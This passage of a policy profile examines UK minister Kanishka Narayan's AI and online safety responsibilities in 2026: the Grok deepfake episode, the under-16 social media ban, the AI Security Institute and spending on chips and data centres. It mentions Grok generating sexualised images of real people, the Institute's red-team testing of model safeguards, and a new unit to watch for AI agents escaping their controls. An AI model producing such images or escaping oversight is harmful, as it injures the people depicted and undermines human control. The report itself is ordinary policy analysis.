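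Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X that morning. Kendall promised to back the regulator if it used its full powers, which include asking a court to block a site in the UK. She also said that a new offence of creating, or asking someone to create, intimate images without consent would come into force that week, and that the government would ban "nudification" apps. The shadow technology secretary supported action against illegal images but thought blocking X would be an extraordinarily serious step. She warned that people close to President Trump had threatened sanctions and that the US–UK technology deal was already on hold.

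X then stopped Grok from producing revealing images of real people in countries where such images are illegal, including for paying users. British pressure probably helped, but Outlook India's *X Tightens Grok AI Controls To Prevent Obscene Deepfakes* links the decision to directives from India's IT ministry and to pressure from several countries. In March, Narayan told MPs that because of the government's stand "the spread of intimate deepfakes has stopped". This was an overstatement, because X had restricted only one tool and MPs had heard in January that offenders were combining Grok with other tools.

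He later claimed more personal credit. In a speech on 12 October 2026, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said he was proud to be "the minister who banned" the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. The main steps towards that ban were these:

| Date | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2025 | The Data (Use and Access) Act, which contains the new offence, becomes law | Parliament, before Narayan was a minister |
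| 12 January 2026 | Announcement that the offence will come into force | Liz Kendall |
| 15 January 2026 | Signature of the order starting the offence | Alex Davies-Jones, a justice minister |
| 6 February 2026 | The offence takes effect | – |
| Spring 2026 | The Crime and Policing Act makes it a priority offence for platforms | Parliament |

Digital Policy Alert gives the date the Act became law, and the signature is on *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026). A later issue of Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes how the offence's status changed. Narayan was the online safety minister for part of this time and defended the policy in the Commons, but he neither created the offence nor brought it into force. His claim is true only if "the minister who banned" means a member of the government that did so.

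The delay is awkward for the whole government. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked why ministers had waited for the Grok scandal to bring the offence into force when they could have done so months earlier, according to Westminster Brief's *Social Media*. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, replied to a similar question that the police and courts needed time to prepare, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026). She also said that the order took effect 21 days after it was signed, which is why the offence did not begin in the week Kendall had named.

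On 1 June 2026, Narayan put before Parliament a change to Ofcom's codes to bring in "hash matching" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The technique turns a known image into a digital fingerprint so that platforms can recognise and block copies. He presented the change as following a commitment by Starmer.

He was sometimes imprecise about timing. On 18 March he told MPs that platforms "now" took down intimate images within 48 hours of being posted. The next day he spoke of watching how the 48-hour rule worked "once it comes into force".

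### Children and social media

On 16 March 2026 Narayan published the Media Literacy Action Plan, a three-year programme to help people judge what they see online and understand how platforms and AI shape it. It covers public awareness, children's education, local help for people who face barriers, and coordination between departments. In 2025 a Lords committee had called for better coordination. Dods credits Narayan with leading the plan, and it is among the measures most clearly his own. It is also modest, as DSIT paid for a pilot publicity campaign and everything else had to fit within existing budgets.

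A much larger question was whether to ban children from social media. The government held a national consultation, *Growing up in the online world*, and Narayan did much of the explaining. Parallel Parliament's *Online Harm* (2026) records that on 24 February he defended the decision to consult first, telling Liberal Democrat MPs that the question was how to act, not whether to. He told the Commons that by 19 March the consultation had drawn almost 25,000 responses, and that he had been visiting schools nearly every week. He noted that people disagreed deeply about what to do.

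On 8 June he stood in for Kendall to answer an urgent question from the Liberal Democrat Munira Wilson about children's online safety. Starmer had just announced that he expected technology companies to build protections into children's phones, and Narayan explained the policy to MPs (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

A week later, on 15 June, Starmer announced in Downing Street that social media would be banned for under-16s. Kendall then made a statement to the Commons. Before she spoke, the Deputy Speaker passed on the Speaker's disappointment that MPs had not heard the news before the press. DSIT's press release, *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026), went out in the names of the department, Kendall and Starmer. Although Starmer and Kendall had announced the ban, Narayan said in October that he had been proud to be the minister "announcing a social media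 ban for under 16s".

The ban is to cover Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and X, following Australia's model. The government also planned to stop under-16s from livestreaming or communicating with strangers online, including in games, and to bar under-18s from chatbots that simulate sexual relationships. Kendall wanted MPs to vote on the regulations by the end of 2026 so the ban could start in early 2027.

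She relied heavily on the consultation, which had by then drawn more than 116,000 responses, 54,000 of them from parents and 14,000 from children. Nine in ten of the parents who responded wanted a ban. Parents who answer a consultation are likely to feel strongly, so the government's representative survey, which found three-quarters support, is a better guide to parents in general.

The shadow technology secretary welcomed the ban but called it an about-turn. According to Westminster Brief's *Social Media Ban for Under-16s* (2026), she said Starmer had opposed the idea six months earlier and had told Labour MPs three times to vote against it. Narayan could not have promised a ban in February even if he had wanted to, because the prime minister had not agreed to one.

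Narayan publicly defended the under-16 social media ban after Starmer decided on it. Three days after the announcement, he took questions from the founder of the parenting site Mumsnet. *Minister insists under-16 social media ban "is going to happen"* (Evans, 2026) quoted him as saying the ban was "not up for negotiation". Lisa Nandy is now responsible for this work, and by September she was setting out the government's next steps on protecting children, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026).

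### The division of work with Liz Kendall

Dods concludes that Kendall led on online safety and made the public case for it, while Narayan became more closely associated with AI growth and adoption. This is right about the most prominent decisions. Kendall made the statements on Grok and the under-16 ban, and called children's online safety her top priority "since day one". Narayan also gave her credit in February 2026, when he told MPs that the Secretary of State's first step had been to make self-harm content a priority offence (Parallel Parliament, *6 Kanishka Narayan debates involving the Cabinet Office*, 2026).

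But Dods understates how much of the routine online safety work fell to him. He took regulations through committee, answered MPs' questions on subjects from videos of animal torture to the harassment of a bereaved family, met parents whose children had died, and pressed Ofcom to act against a suicide forum. Kendall made most of the decisions, which is the usual split between a Secretary of State and a junior minister. Two of the three claims in his October speech blurred the difference between his work and her decisions. The third, about Musk, was fairer to her, since he said he had stood up to "the richest man in the world" alongside the Secretary of State. Burnham had sacked Kendall in July, before the speech.

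### AI and copyright

Narayan's brief included the Intellectual Property Office, which made him the junior minister for one of the government's most difficult AI disputes, over whether companies may train AI models on books, music, pictures and other copyright works without the owners' permission. In December 2024 the government had proposed allowing this unless an owner opted out. Writers, musicians and film-makers objected strongly. The Data (Use and Access) Act then required an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development, both due by 18 March 2026.

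Kendall also led on this issue. In January she told MPs that she and Nandy, then Culture Secretary, had been "engaging deeply" on it and would give an update by the March deadline. She wanted to support creative workers while letting British AI developers and academics use the technology, and said that finding a way to do both would be "no easy task".

On 19 March, the day after the deadline, Narayan told MPs that the government was looking at labelling and personality rights. Labelling would tell people when AI had produced what they were seeing or hearing. Personality rights would give people some control over imitations of their face or voice. These measures matter to performers, but they do not settle whether a company may train a model on someone's work. He promised a further update "soon" but gave no date.

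In his other recorded remark about the Office that month, on a less contentious subject, he told an MP who had asked about universities that "IP capitalisation" (making money from patents and other intellectual property) was an important part of his work with it.

### The delayed AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. When Narayan became AI minister, the government had not introduced a bill, and testing by the AI Security Institute still depended on companies' cooperation. In January 2026 the Conservative Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, complained to Kendall that MPs were still waiting for news. Kendall's reply dealt with copyright and did not mention the bill.

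Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, pressed Narayan on the same point on 20 May, asking whether voluntary commitments were enough given scientists' warnings that advanced AI could threaten human existence. Narayan pointed to existing rules on how people and businesses use AI, the new powers over chatbots, and the Institute's expertise. The rules and the chatbot powers do not directly address the danger Mohamed raised, because they apply to particular uses of AI and not to the development of the most powerful models. The Institute studies that danger, but Narayan did not say it could stop a company from releasing a model.

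Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP and former minister, then said that the Institute's testing had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan answered that many of the images were already illegal and that the government had "ongoing conversations on further policy". In his next answer he defended the Institute's work, saying it had been able to engage with Anthropic's Mythos model before the company deployed it.

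The Liberal Democrat Victoria Collins asked Narayan, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" He replied that the government had a very clear strategy and cited its progress on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for growth and adoption. He did not say whether there would be a bill. Kendall's department closed two months later without having introduced one. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as still struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

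## The Cabinet Office half of the brief: strategy, the AI Taskforce and the AI Security Institute

Narayan's official page, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists five items under the Cabinet Office: AI strategy, the AI Taskforce, the AI Security Institute, the AI Economics Institute and public sector adoption. Haigh is the minister in charge, though the Treasury shares responsibility for the Economics Institute. The Security Institute has by far the clearest budget of the five.

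### AI strategy

In practice, this item means deciding what the government wants from AI and in what order, and getting other departments to act on it. Narayan inherited most of the content. The government's January 2026 progress report on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* listed five AI Growth Zones, free computing for researchers, a National Data Library that opens up public-sector data, and a Sovereign AI unit with up to £500 million to invest. Rachel Reeves, Starmer's Chancellor, had also set the goal of making the UK the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, in a speech the government previewed under the title *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*.

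The 2025 Spending Review allocated £2 billion to AI for 2026–27 to 2029–30, Highways Magazine reported. Much of that pays for Growth Zones, computing and Sovereign AI, which are now in the BIST half of Narayan's brief. The Cabinet Office's strategy therefore depends heavily on BIST's budget.

Narayan can set priorities, draft proposals and argue for them in Cabinet. If he wanted to move £50 million from supercomputers to training nurses to use AI, for example, he could write the plan, but Reynolds would have to give up the money, the health department would have to run the training, and the Treasury would have to accept the change.

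Narayan said in October that Burnham had made AI a central focus of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. He wants the AI Security Institute to help shape technical standards for advanced AI, and he announced that it would publish a first list of areas for progress that afternoon.

### The AI Taskforce

The Taskforce's main purpose is to direct the government's AI strategy and carry it out, according to *AI to power change at the heart of government*. It also leads efforts to get the public sector to use AI. The July announcement gave no staff numbers or budget, so it is hard to tell whether the Taskforce is a small policy team or a unit that can build things itself.

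Its reporting lines are unusual:

- Narayan leads the Taskforce.
- The unit reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, who as Cabinet Secretary is the country's most senior civil servant.
- Lord Vallance chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to Burnham.
- The unit sits with Haigh in the OPMC, alongside No 10.

Officials in the unit therefore report to a minister and a civil servant, neither of whom is the chair. Vallance has the most direct line to the prime minister but no published authority over the staff.

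#### If Narayan and Vallance disagree

If Narayan wanted the Taskforce to spend its first year on AI tools for jobcentres and Vallance wanted to put hospitals first, Narayan would have the stronger day-to-day position under the published reporting lines. If Romeo agreed with him, the officials would start on jobcentres.

Romeo might side with Vallance instead. Under the Ministerial Code, the question would then go to Haigh and, if she could not settle it, to Burnham and the Cabinet Secretary. That last step would work poorly for a Taskforce dispute, because Romeo is the Cabinet Secretary and would already have taken a side.

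Vallance can also go straight to Burnham. He stopped being a minister in July, so the Code's procedure for disputes between ministers does not cover him, and the announcement does not require him to raise a disagreement with Narayan or Haigh first. The announcement does not specify whether he can veto plans or whether they need his approval. Burnham could back either Vallance or Narayan, and his decision would be final.

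Vallance would have a lot of influence in such an argument. He was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and then science minister, whereas Narayan has been in Parliament for little more than two years. But Vallance also chairs the Oxford–Cambridge Growth Corridor, a plan to develop the area between the two cities, and this work will take up some of his time. Narayan and Romeo will probably make most of the routine decisions because officials bring them to the two of them.

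#### The Vaccine Taskforce model

The government says it modelled the unit partly on the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. Vallance pushed for that taskforce in spring 2020. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired it until the end of the year and reported directly to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. She brought in people who knew how to develop and manufacture drugs, and they worked alongside civil servants in the business department.

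The Vaccine Taskforce ordered several vaccines before anyone knew which would work, accepting that some of the money would be wasted. A small panel of ministers approved the purchases quickly. By the time the regulator approved the first vaccine in December 2020, the Taskforce had arranged access to seven.

According to the July announcement, an "empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" can get unusual results. It also describes Vallance as best known for leading the Vaccine Taskforce and delivering the vaccination programme. This gives him too much credit, since Bingham ran the buying and the NHS gave most of the injections. But he played an important part in creating the taskforce, and he knows better than most people in government why it worked.

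The AI Taskforce copies only some of this. Bingham ran her unit and answered to the prime minister, while Narayan and Vallance split those two jobs at the AI Taskforce. Bingham's team also had billions of pounds to spend, and anyone could check whether Britain had enough doses of a working vaccine. Part of the AI Taskforce's remit is to "transform public services", which is much harder to measure. During the pandemic, other departments had strong reasons to cooperate, which they may not have when the Taskforce asks them to change their computer systems.

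### The AI Security Institute

Sunak's government set up the Institute in November 2023. Narayan said in October that it had over a hundred technical experts. Typically, a company gives them access to a model, often before release. They test it for abilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, for example by having it try to break into a simulated computer network, and they try to get round the company's safeguards. The company can then fix the weaknesses they find, and ministers learn what the model can do.

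Until July the Institute was a directorate of DSIT, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it. Because it was not a separate legal body, Burnham could move it without an Act of Parliament. The Institute joined the Taskforce in the OPMC, and Narayan, who had overseen it at DSIT, kept it in his brief.

The Spending Review gave the Institute £240 million out of the £2 billion for AI. The Treasury added £120 million in October 2026. If both sums cover the same four years, the Institute has £360 million, or about £90 million a year.

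Narayan can influence what the Institute studies, argue for its budget and propose what the government should do about its findings, but he cannot use it to block a model. In October he compared the Institute to the factory inspectors whom Parliament created in 1833, starting with four men for thousands of mills. His point was that laws achieve little without experts who can act on them. However, the inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, while the Institute mostly relies on companies to give it access.

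#### What reaches the minister

In two pilots, officials used advanced AI models to defend government computer systems. The pilots helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, according to *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a release the Cabinet Office issued jointly with the Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and DCMS. The total does not show how many of the flaws were serious. Such a result gives a minister good reason to use the models on more government systems, but also reason to worry that attackers with similar models could search the same systems for the same flaws.

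Narayan responded to both on 12 October. He announced that the government would extend the pilots. He also confirmed that the Institute was testing the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government.

The Cabinet Office added that the Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The government also promised to support AI verification, the young field of checking whether a company's claims about how it built and tested a system are true, but put off the details to the coming months.

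#### Jade Leung's new posts

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung held two full-time posts, as the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and as the Institute's chief technology officer. She gave up both because of personal circumstances. She became Vice-Chair of the Institute and Security Advisor to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course" and did not mention a new chief technology officer.

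The government lost a good deal of Leung's time through this change, though the announcement's title makes it sound like a promotion. She had helped to set up the Institute and build its research programme, and Narayan also credited her with an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones. While she held both posts, she advised the prime minister on AI every day and knew the Institute's technical work from the inside. In her new posts she still connects the Institute with the Taskforce. The change probably also makes Burnham rely more on Vallance for advice, at least until a new adviser settles in.

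### The AI Economics Institute

The AI Economics Institute studies how AI affects jobs, productivity and growth. On 8 June 2026, six weeks before DSIT closed, the Treasury and DSIT presented it as a joint research organisation in *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. A director and a chief economist run its work. The institute absorbed DSIT's Future of Work Unit, and its team combines civil servants with outside researchers. The founding papers give no headcount or budget.

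The government had little good evidence to work with. Many estimates of AI's effect on jobs look at "exposure", meaning which tasks AI might be able to do. An exposure study can show that AI could draft a solicitor's letter, for example, but not whether law firms are using it to do so or are hiring fewer trainees as a result. The UK government's prospectus, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), therefore gives the Institute two tasks:

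- collecting data on how firms actually use AI and what happens to their workers, wages and productivity
- building models of how the whole economy might change, and testing how far the results depend on assumptions, such as how quickly firms adopt AI or how easily people who lose work find other jobs

The prospectus also covers who gains from AI. Britain imports more AI services and infrastructure than it exports, so British firms could become more productive while a large part of the profit goes abroad.

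Some of the data will come from companies. More than 20 large employers, including BT and EDF, agreed to share information on their use of AI, and LinkedIn provides data on skills and hiring. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a joint statement promising to collaborate. AI companies can see how people use their products, which no official survey can match, but they have a commercial interest in what the research concludes. The Institute also plans to use tax and official survey data, which should help it check what the companies provide.

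A dispute in November over AI's potential contribution to growth showed why the government might want its own economists. Ministers had used a figure of £400 billion, which Narayan wrote came from a report commissioned by Google (Stan, 2026, *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*). The government now expects £120 billion by 2030, less than a third as much. In the October Budget, the Treasury relied on estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The Institute exists to do work such as narrowing that wide range.

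Narayan has limited control over the Institute. He shares that control with the Treasury, and both founding papers describe the Institute as "not a policy-setting body". He can ask it to study, for example, what happens to call-centre workers in south Wales, since the government wants live policy questions to shape its research. The ministers responsible for employment and skills would decide on any help for those workers. The Treasury also takes an active part. The Chancellor confirmed a plan to open the Institute to cooperation with other G7 countries, in the announcement of a *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

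HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £10 million a year for studying jobs, but the government has not confirmed whether the Institute will receive it. The Treasury describes the money as leading the UK's work on "how AI will reshape jobs and industry", which is very close to the Institute's purpose, but does not name a recipient in that passage. The Institute is the most likely one because it is partly the Treasury's own and already has a programme on the future of work.

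### Public sector adoption

This item covers the use of AI by departments, hospitals, schools, councils and other public bodies. According to the July announcement, the Taskforce leads on "enabling" that use. The word is accurate, because Narayan can offer expertise, publicise what works and press other ministers, but he does not run the services that would use the technology. He also does not run the Government Digital Service, which went to DCMS.

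For example, the Taskforce could run a trial in a few hospitals of a tool that drafts discharge letters to GPs, and publish how much time it saved. Narayan could then urge the Health Secretary to roll it out across England. The health department and the NHS would decide whether to do so, individual hospitals might have to pay for it, and the medicines regulator might need to approve the tool if it did more than write letters. The Welsh Government is responsible for the NHS in Narayan's own constituency, so he would also have to persuade ministers in Cardiff if the tool were to be used there.

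The funding is also split between programmes. Highways Magazine reported that Reeves's Spending Review included plans for a public sector AI adoption fund. The £100 million competition, which is for start-ups working on problems such as NHS waiting lists, patient care and cyber security, belongs to Sovereign AI. Holding both posts should help Narayan here, because he can match the companies that BIST supports with departments that need their products, though he would still have to find departments willing to buy them.

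The cyber defence pilots are the best recent example of adoption, and they suggest where it is easiest. AI is good at finding flaws in software, the results are easy to check, and no member of the public loses a benefit or gets a wrong diagnosis because of a false alarm. Adoption will be harder in hospitals and jobcentres, where mistakes can have those effects.

### The October 2026 security package

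On 24 October 2026, four days before his first Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced several hundred million pounds for AI. The package also backed British chip designers and AI companies, but its largest sums were for security. HM Treasury listed four security sums, totalling £415 million. The table splits the biosecurity money in two because different organisations will do the work.

| Item | Amount | Is it in Narayan's brief? |
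|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Yes, under Haigh |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Partly: the Cabinet Office is setting it up, but it will be independent |
| Disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments | £65 million | Not listed |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Not listed |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Not listed |

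Only the £120 million goes to an organisation on Narayan's official list.

#### The biosecurity laboratory

The laboratory will use AI to spot outbreaks and biological attacks earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Narayan called it a "major new global institution" and was its main ministerial advocate in the Treasury's announcement. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says it will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee and, the government hopes, some charitable funding. Narayan can influence its purpose and the terms of its grant while officials set it up, but afterwards he will have less say over it than over the Security Institute, which is part of his department.

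The government says the laboratory has backing of up to £300 million, of which only £100 million is public money. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. Credits let the laboratory use a company's models without paying, and probably cost the company less than their face value. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a London company, will contribute AI models for biology.

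These gifts could be very useful, since the laboratory will need the best models and could not easily build its own. They also deepen the government's reliance on two companies whose models the Security Institute tests. A minister deciding whether to restrict those companies would have to consider what the laboratory could lose.

The other £65 million is for monitoring disease and developing treatments against the most worrying germs. The wider biosecurity programme involves the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They answer to health, environment and defence ministers, so Narayan can coordinate with them but not direct them.

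#### Cyber defence

The National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend British computer networks. Its £60 million includes a £25 million fund for British AI and cyber security companies. The £70 million vulnerability centre will use AI to search for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and in the wider economy.

Others in government have led this work. The head of GCHQ said in May that her staff had drawn up the blueprint for a national cyber defence based on AI agents, as SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) reported. The Cyber Shield appears to have grown out of that plan. The Security Minister announced £90 million for cyber resilience in April, according to the UK government (2026). The government also has a Cyber Minister, Liz Lloyd. Narayan spoke for the October package alongside Dan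 Jarvis, the Security Minister, but that does not mean he is in charge of it.

#### What the Budget confirmed

Healey confirmed all four security sums in the Budget on 28 October (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). He also announced £24 million to improve cyber security in hospitals, schools, councils and other public services, and a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable when a cyber attack succeeds.

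The main new item was £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will watch for AI agents that escape their intended controls and respond when they do. It follows closely from the Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre's joint work on AI incidents, which Narayan had announced two weeks earlier. The unit would come within his brief if it joined the Institute, but would answer to other ministers if it were based at the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

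## The business department half of the brief: computing power, chips and British AI companies

Nine of the 14 items in Narayan's brief belong to BIST. Data infrastructure, AI Growth Zones and the AI Research Resource are about computing power. Semiconductors, robotics and Sovereign AI are about British industry. AI for science, and AI innovation and adoption across the economy, are about getting people to use the technology. The remaining item, "AI policy", is the hardest to define and comes first in the list in *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*.

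### Data centres and the price of power

Data infrastructure mostly means data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models. Private companies build nearly all of them, so the government influences their construction mainly through access to land and electricity.

The government set out a new bargain with developers in HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), which came out on Budget day, 28 October. It estimates that Britain will need 6 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centre capacity by 2030. Running constantly, that much capacity would use about a sixth as much electricity as the whole country uses now. To get extra help, a data centre that the government considers "strategic" has to:

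- cover the energy costs it creates, so that households and other businesses do not pay them
- agree a plan with the local community for substantial investment in the area
- use little water, and spend no more than 0.3 units of energy on cooling and other overheads for every unit its computers use
- create jobs and apprenticeships, and favour British suppliers, including companies that develop AI hardware
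- provide secure computing for the NHS and other public services.

The government encourages other data centres to do the same but does not require it.

In return, strategic projects get help connecting to the grid. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), the government will reserve connections for them, including capacity freed when other projects leave the queue. It will also look for places with spare capacity before 2030 and help developers transfer existing connection contracts to strategic sites. In exceptional cases, it will let a site generate its own power until the grid connection is ready.

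The Covenant gives Narayan the new job of chairing a Ministerial Control Centre, with support from a Treasury minister and energy ministers. He should therefore have a real say in which projects get electricity first, although other ministers hold most of the legal powers over planning and energy. The government has not yet defined "strategic", so no developer can be sure that its project will qualify.

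Faster grid connections may not be enough to get planned data centres built. Research by the group Science Works, reported in *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026), found that only 13% of planned capacity was under construction and more than two-fifths had no announced tenants. Will Stone, who contributed to the research, concluded that demand for British computing "might be low". But poor access to power also drives tenants away. Microsoft pulled out of a large AI data centre planned in Essex with the British start-up Nscale after delays in securing electricity threatened the timetable.

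The price of electricity is a separate problem from grid connection. Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* links to an earlier report that high power costs were holding back the government's plans for British AI. A 100-megawatt data centre running all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, so each extra £10 per megawatt-hour adds nearly £9 million to its annual electricity bill. Companies can train models in almost any country with enough power and chips, so they will compare prices before choosing Britain.

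The October Budget did little to reduce electricity costs for data centres. According to the Budget report, 10,000 energy-intensive firms will get a discount of 20–25% on electricity from April 2027, but the scheme is for manufacturers. Data centres have a better chance of cheaper power in certain AI Growth Zones.

### AI Growth Zones

Local authorities and developers propose sites for the zones, and the government chooses among them. It looks mainly for local support and for land that can get a large supply of electricity, normally at least 500 megawatts by 2030. *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, a policy paper from November 2025, argues that Britain cannot build enough data centres without removing "regulatory frictions" and making sites more attractive to investors.

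A chosen zone gets help with planning and a faster route to a grid connection. The government also promised each one £5 million for local skills and AI adoption. In Scotland and parts of northern England, data centres in the zones are due to get discounted electricity from 2027, because they can use some of the wind power that the grid often cannot carry south. When the grid cannot carry it, the grid operator pays wind farms to switch off.

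There are five zones:

- Culham, in Oxfordshire
- the North East of England, with sites around Blyth and North Tyneside
- Lanarkshire, in Scotland
- North Wales, on Anglesey and in Gwynedd
- South Wales, from Newport to Bridgend, as described in techUK's *New package puts AI at the heart of “national renewal”* (2025).

The South Wales zone includes the former Ford plant that Narayan had mentioned to MPs. City AM's *Autumn Budget* put the zone's value at £10 billion and the number of jobs at more than 5,000. These forecasts work out at up to £2 million of investment per job. Data centres are expensive to build and equip but need few people to run, so the zones will probably do more for computing capacity than for employment.

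Narayan's constituency, the Vale of Glamorgan, lies between Cardiff and Bridgend, and he had called for a zone there as a backbencher. Another minister should take any decision that favours a site in or near the constituency.

### The AI Research Resource

The Resource offers free time on supercomputers, and is the only large supply of computing in Narayan's brief that the state buys for itself. In June 2026 the government said it would double the amount available to companies backed by the Sovereign AI fund, according to IFA Magazine. Free computing is worth a lot to a start-up, which might otherwise spend much of its investors' money renting chips.

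Those companies now compete with academics for the same machines, at least until the planned expansion gives both groups more. The government is also using the Resource to help British chip companies by buying some of their first products for it.

### Semiconductors

The main programme for chips is the *UK AI Hardware Plan*, which Starmer's government announced in June 2026 and valued at £1.1 billion. *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the press release for it, and Government Technology's *£1.1 billion to back chip firms* give these main parts:

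| Part of the plan | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI supercomputer, including £400 million for chips | £750 million |
| British Business Bank money for a hardware investment fund led by Playground Global, a Silicon Valley firm | Up to £150 million |
| AI Hardware Innovation Programme | £120 million |
| Doctoral training, bursaries and other skills | £45 million |
| Expansion of the Scaling Inference Lab | At least £20 million |

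About two-thirds of the total was probably not new money. RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) identified the supercomputer as the one in Edinburgh. By January, the government had already promised up to £750 million for it.

The *UK AI Hardware Plan* builds on Britain's strengths in chip design, advanced materials and photonics, which uses light to carry or process information. Factories abroad, above all in Taiwan, make the most advanced processors. Most of the £1.1 billion pays for a computer, research and design, although The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026), reporting on an interview Narayan gave to the Financial Times, described it as a push for chip manufacturing.

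The government's estimate of what Britain could earn from AI chips is also uncertain. In June it said the global market for AI chips would be worth $1 trillion in the early 2030s, and that a 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion. In December it said the whole semiconductor industry would be worth $1 trillion by 2030. AI chips are only part of that industry, so on the December figure a 5% share of the AI chip market would be worth less than $50 billion.

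#### Buying chips before they exist

The advance market commitment, a promise to buy British chips if they meet a set standard, has led to contracts. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) announced on 6 December that Fractile, OLIX and Lumai would share £146.8 million. That is nearly all of the £150 million committed in the Hardware Plan, which had raised the total from the £100 million announced in an AI package the week before the November 2025 Budget.

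Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once but use a lot of power and get very hot. The three companies are trying to do the same work more efficiently, in some cases using light. Lumai's Iris servers will go into the AI Research Resource. Fractile's chief executive expects the AI Security Institute to use his company's hardware too. The government forecasts that the contracts will create 450 jobs.

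Narayan described the policy as "using the power of the state to buy their hardware early". This carries a risk because the government is both a customer of Fractile and OLIX and, through its Sovereign AI fund, a shareholder in them. A public contract makes those shares more valuable, and officials judging whether the chips work will know that a failure would also hurt the fund. BIST could reduce this risk by having separate people run the tests and by publishing the results.

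### Sovereign AI and robotics

The £500 million Sovereign AI fund opened in April 2026. It buys shares in young companies alongside private investors, much like the venture capital firms where Narayan used to work. Unlike a private fund, it can also offer them time on public supercomputers. Computer Weekly reported that the first group of start-ups included companies working on supercomputing and drug discovery. By September the fund had backed 11 companies, according to The Datatech Times' *UK Sovereign AI Unit backs eleven companies with £500m mandate* (2026).

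Sovereign AI's two best-documented investments are both in chips. In August it joined a funding round of at least £100 million for OLIX, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). In November it joined a round of more than £500 million for Fractile, which valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The other investors in Fractile included the government-owned British Business Bank and three American firms: Lightspeed, Redpoint and CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

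Fractile's funding round was as large as Sovereign AI's entire original budget, so the fund can have supplied only a minority of it. The state will share in any profit, and its support may reassure other investors. But a small shareholding would not normally let the state stop Fractile from moving abroad or selling itself to a foreign company.

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the government can block a takeover that threatens national security. The Investment Security Unit, which handles these cases, moved from the Cabinet Office to BIST in July, according to *Machinery of Government changes*. The unit is not on Narayan's list of responsibilities, and the power to block takeovers belongs to the Secretary of State.

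Some in the industry consider the fund far too small. In September technology executives asked the government for £20 billion (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*), 40 times the original fund. The executives have an obvious interest in a larger fund, but their figure is closer to what it costs to compete with the largest American AI companies.

For robotics, Narayan relies heavily on the same fund. In March he named "embodied" AI as one of its priorities. In October the Treasury announced a "new focus area" of physical and industrial AI, which covers robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing (Ingham, 2026, *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*). This mostly broadens the March priority.

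### The industrial part of the October package

The security sums in the Treasury's announcement of 24 October came to £415 million. The main industrial sums came to £168 million:

| Item | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | More direct investment in British AI companies |
| Sovereign AI's R&D Procurement Scheme | £60 million | Buying research and development |
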